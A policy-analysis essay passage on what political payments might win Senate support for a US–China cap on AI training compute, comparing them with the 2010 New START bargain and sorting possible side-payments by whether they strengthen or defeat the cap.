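In September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate's leaders about AI. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition asked for mandatory government safety standards, independent audits, and freedom for the states to pass stricter laws. It did not ask for a cap on computing power. But a president negotiating a cap would have to deal with groups like these as well as with the industry, and each could ask for something, whereas the president in 2010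 could concentrate on a few senators.

It is also unclear who could serve as the trusted expert. Many of the people who know most about training AI work for AI companies. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that the leaders of those companies were becoming a "monumental political liability" in Washington. The directors of the nuclear laboratories also had a financial interest in the 2010 bargain, yet Republicans quoted them with respect. An outside evaluator might be trusted more, though Sacks has questioned the independence of METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

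Nuclear forces change slowly, so a ten-year spending plan made sense for submarines that take more than a decade to build. According to MIRI's draft, a halt might have to last for decades, while the technology it restricts changes every few months. A skeptical senator would therefore have good reason to want payment at the start.

### Payments that would fit a cap

In a one-sentence note on how the United States might gather its chips into monitored sites, Scher and colleagues say the government could seize private property for public use under the Fifth Amendment if it paid the owners. The draft also suggests that other countries might join in return for security benefits and access to computing for permitted uses.

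The table sorts some possible payments by how they would affect a cap. It is inferred from how the caps would work and does not record anyone's offers or demands.

| Payment | Likely recipients | Effect on the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Money for monitoring | Senators who distrust China | Strengthens it |
| Readiness to resume training | Senators who expect the agreement to fail | Fits a freeze, but conflicts with a deep cut |
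| Buying chips from their owners | AI and data center companies | Makes a reduction easier |
| Written assurances about exempt uses | Hospitals, carmakers and other users | Harmless if the exemptions are narrow |
| An exemption for military AI | Defense hawks | Could defeat it |
| Funding for more efficient training | AI companies and researchers | Defeats it |

Funding for monitoring is the easiest payment to defend. MIRI's draft relies on intelligence agencies to find chips, inspectors to visit them, and eventually tamper-resistant features that show what a chip is doing. Funding this work would reassure senators who fear cheating and make cheating harder. Chip makers could earn back some of their losses by designing the new features. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs made a similar request for better ways to detect Soviet nuclear tests.

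They also asked for readiness to resume testing. A president could likewise promise to keep idle chips in working order and their engineers employed, so that American companies could start training again if China broke the agreement. MIRI's draft already does part of this by leaving the chips in place.

But China would have the same ability. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country with its chips intact might be able to break out of the agreement quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would give others time to react. A real reduction would therefore protect better against cheating, but it would remove the hedge that makes a freeze easier to accept, so its supporters would have to offer skeptics something else.

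Buying the companies' chips would answer their most direct complaint. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, a million H100s would have cost about $31 billion, more than a third of the ten-year total that Obama promised for warheads and the weapons complex. Used chips would be cheaper, but their owners would also want to be paid for buildings, power contracts and lost profits. Under a milder cap, a company that kept its chips but could no longer train large models might have no legal right to compensation, and Congress would then have to decide whether to pay anyway.

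Assurances about exempt uses would cost the government very little. The draft allows exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety tests, and anyone could keep running existing models in monitored sites. A president could give these assurances in a letter to senators, as Obama did on missile defense. The exemptions would have to be narrow, because the draft allows exempt projects to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, and a company might otherwise train a general-purpose model and describe it as a medical one.

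### Payments that could defeat it

Obama could safely offer senators spending that New START did not restrict in return for approving the treaty, because a new uranium plant did not add to the number of warheads the treaty counted.

With AI, the obvious unrestricted area is research on how to get more out of the same computing power. A president might offer grants for this research to companies that had lost the right to train larger models, and senators might support the grants as a way to keep the American lead. But the grants could weaken the cap. If they raised the yearly improvement from threefold to fourfold, then after three years a model trained at the limit would match one that would have needed 64 times as much computing power at the start, instead of 27 times.

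MIRI's draft would forbid such grants because it bans the research they would fund. A cap on computing power alone would leave the grants legal, and they would probably be popular. Kennedy's 1963 bargain went wrong in a similar way, when weapons development continued underground.

A military exemption would be just as damaging. Defense hawks would have good reasons to ask for one, but China would ask for the same. Inspectors could hardly check secret military sites, so the large training runs might move there.

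A promise to keep export controls on chips would please senators who worry about China and add nothing to the budget. But the draft directs its export controls at countries outside the agreement, and China would be one of the agreement's leaders. China might refuse to sign while the United States restricted its chip supply, or it might sign and treat the controls as grounds for leaving. Obama's assurances on missile defense created a similar difficulty with Russia.

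### Could a cap pass without payments?

A president whom senators saw as a hawk might not need to pay for an endorsement, and Trump might be such a president. He has backed more data centers and let AI companies police themselves, so nobody could easily say he signed a cap because he likes regulation. His government also set up a hotline with China in September for reporting AI incidents, a step that Amodei praised.

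The same record suggests that Trump would not seek a deep cut. Although a hawk's support greatly helps an agreement, hawks are less likely to want one.

Public alarm could also reduce what senators demand in return for supporting a cap. Most Americans had heard little about New START before the vote, so a senator could oppose it without much electoral risk. AI gets far more attention. In late 2025 more than 50,000 people signed an open letter calling for a ban on the development of superintelligence, and the AI Safety Newsletter described the campaign's supporters as a bipartisan coalition. If enough voters were frightened, a senator who demanded a favor in exchange for a vote might look irresponsible.

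Signatures on a letter don't show what most voters want, however, and people who are alarmed about AI don't always support a cap. The groups that wrote to the Senate in September were worried about catastrophe but also mentioned child safety and chatbots. Congress could respond to public fear with domestic rules that are much easier to pass than an agreement with China.

Industry support, like chemical manufacturers' support for the Chemical Weapons Convention, is the most promising of these possibilities for a mild limit. AI companies that fear slowing down alone have a reason to want a rule that binds all their competitors, and they would not need compensation for a rule they had requested.

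Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have asked for an exemption from antitrust law, though, which is a kind of payment even if it costs the Treasury nothing. Sacks accused their companies of wanting a cartel. In 2010 the president was offering payments to skeptics, whereas in September 2026 the companies were offering restraint, and Sacks, a skeptic, told them to provide it without getting anything in return.

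MIRI's draft relies on persuasion to create political will, arguing that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be enough to make governments act. A senator who believed that estimate would be unlikely to withhold a vote to get a data center. One who thought losing the AI race to China was the greater danger might refuse any payment, much as some senators in 1999 thought nothing could replace nuclear tests. Payments would matter most to senators who were unsure about both dangers and had companies or data centers to protect in their states.
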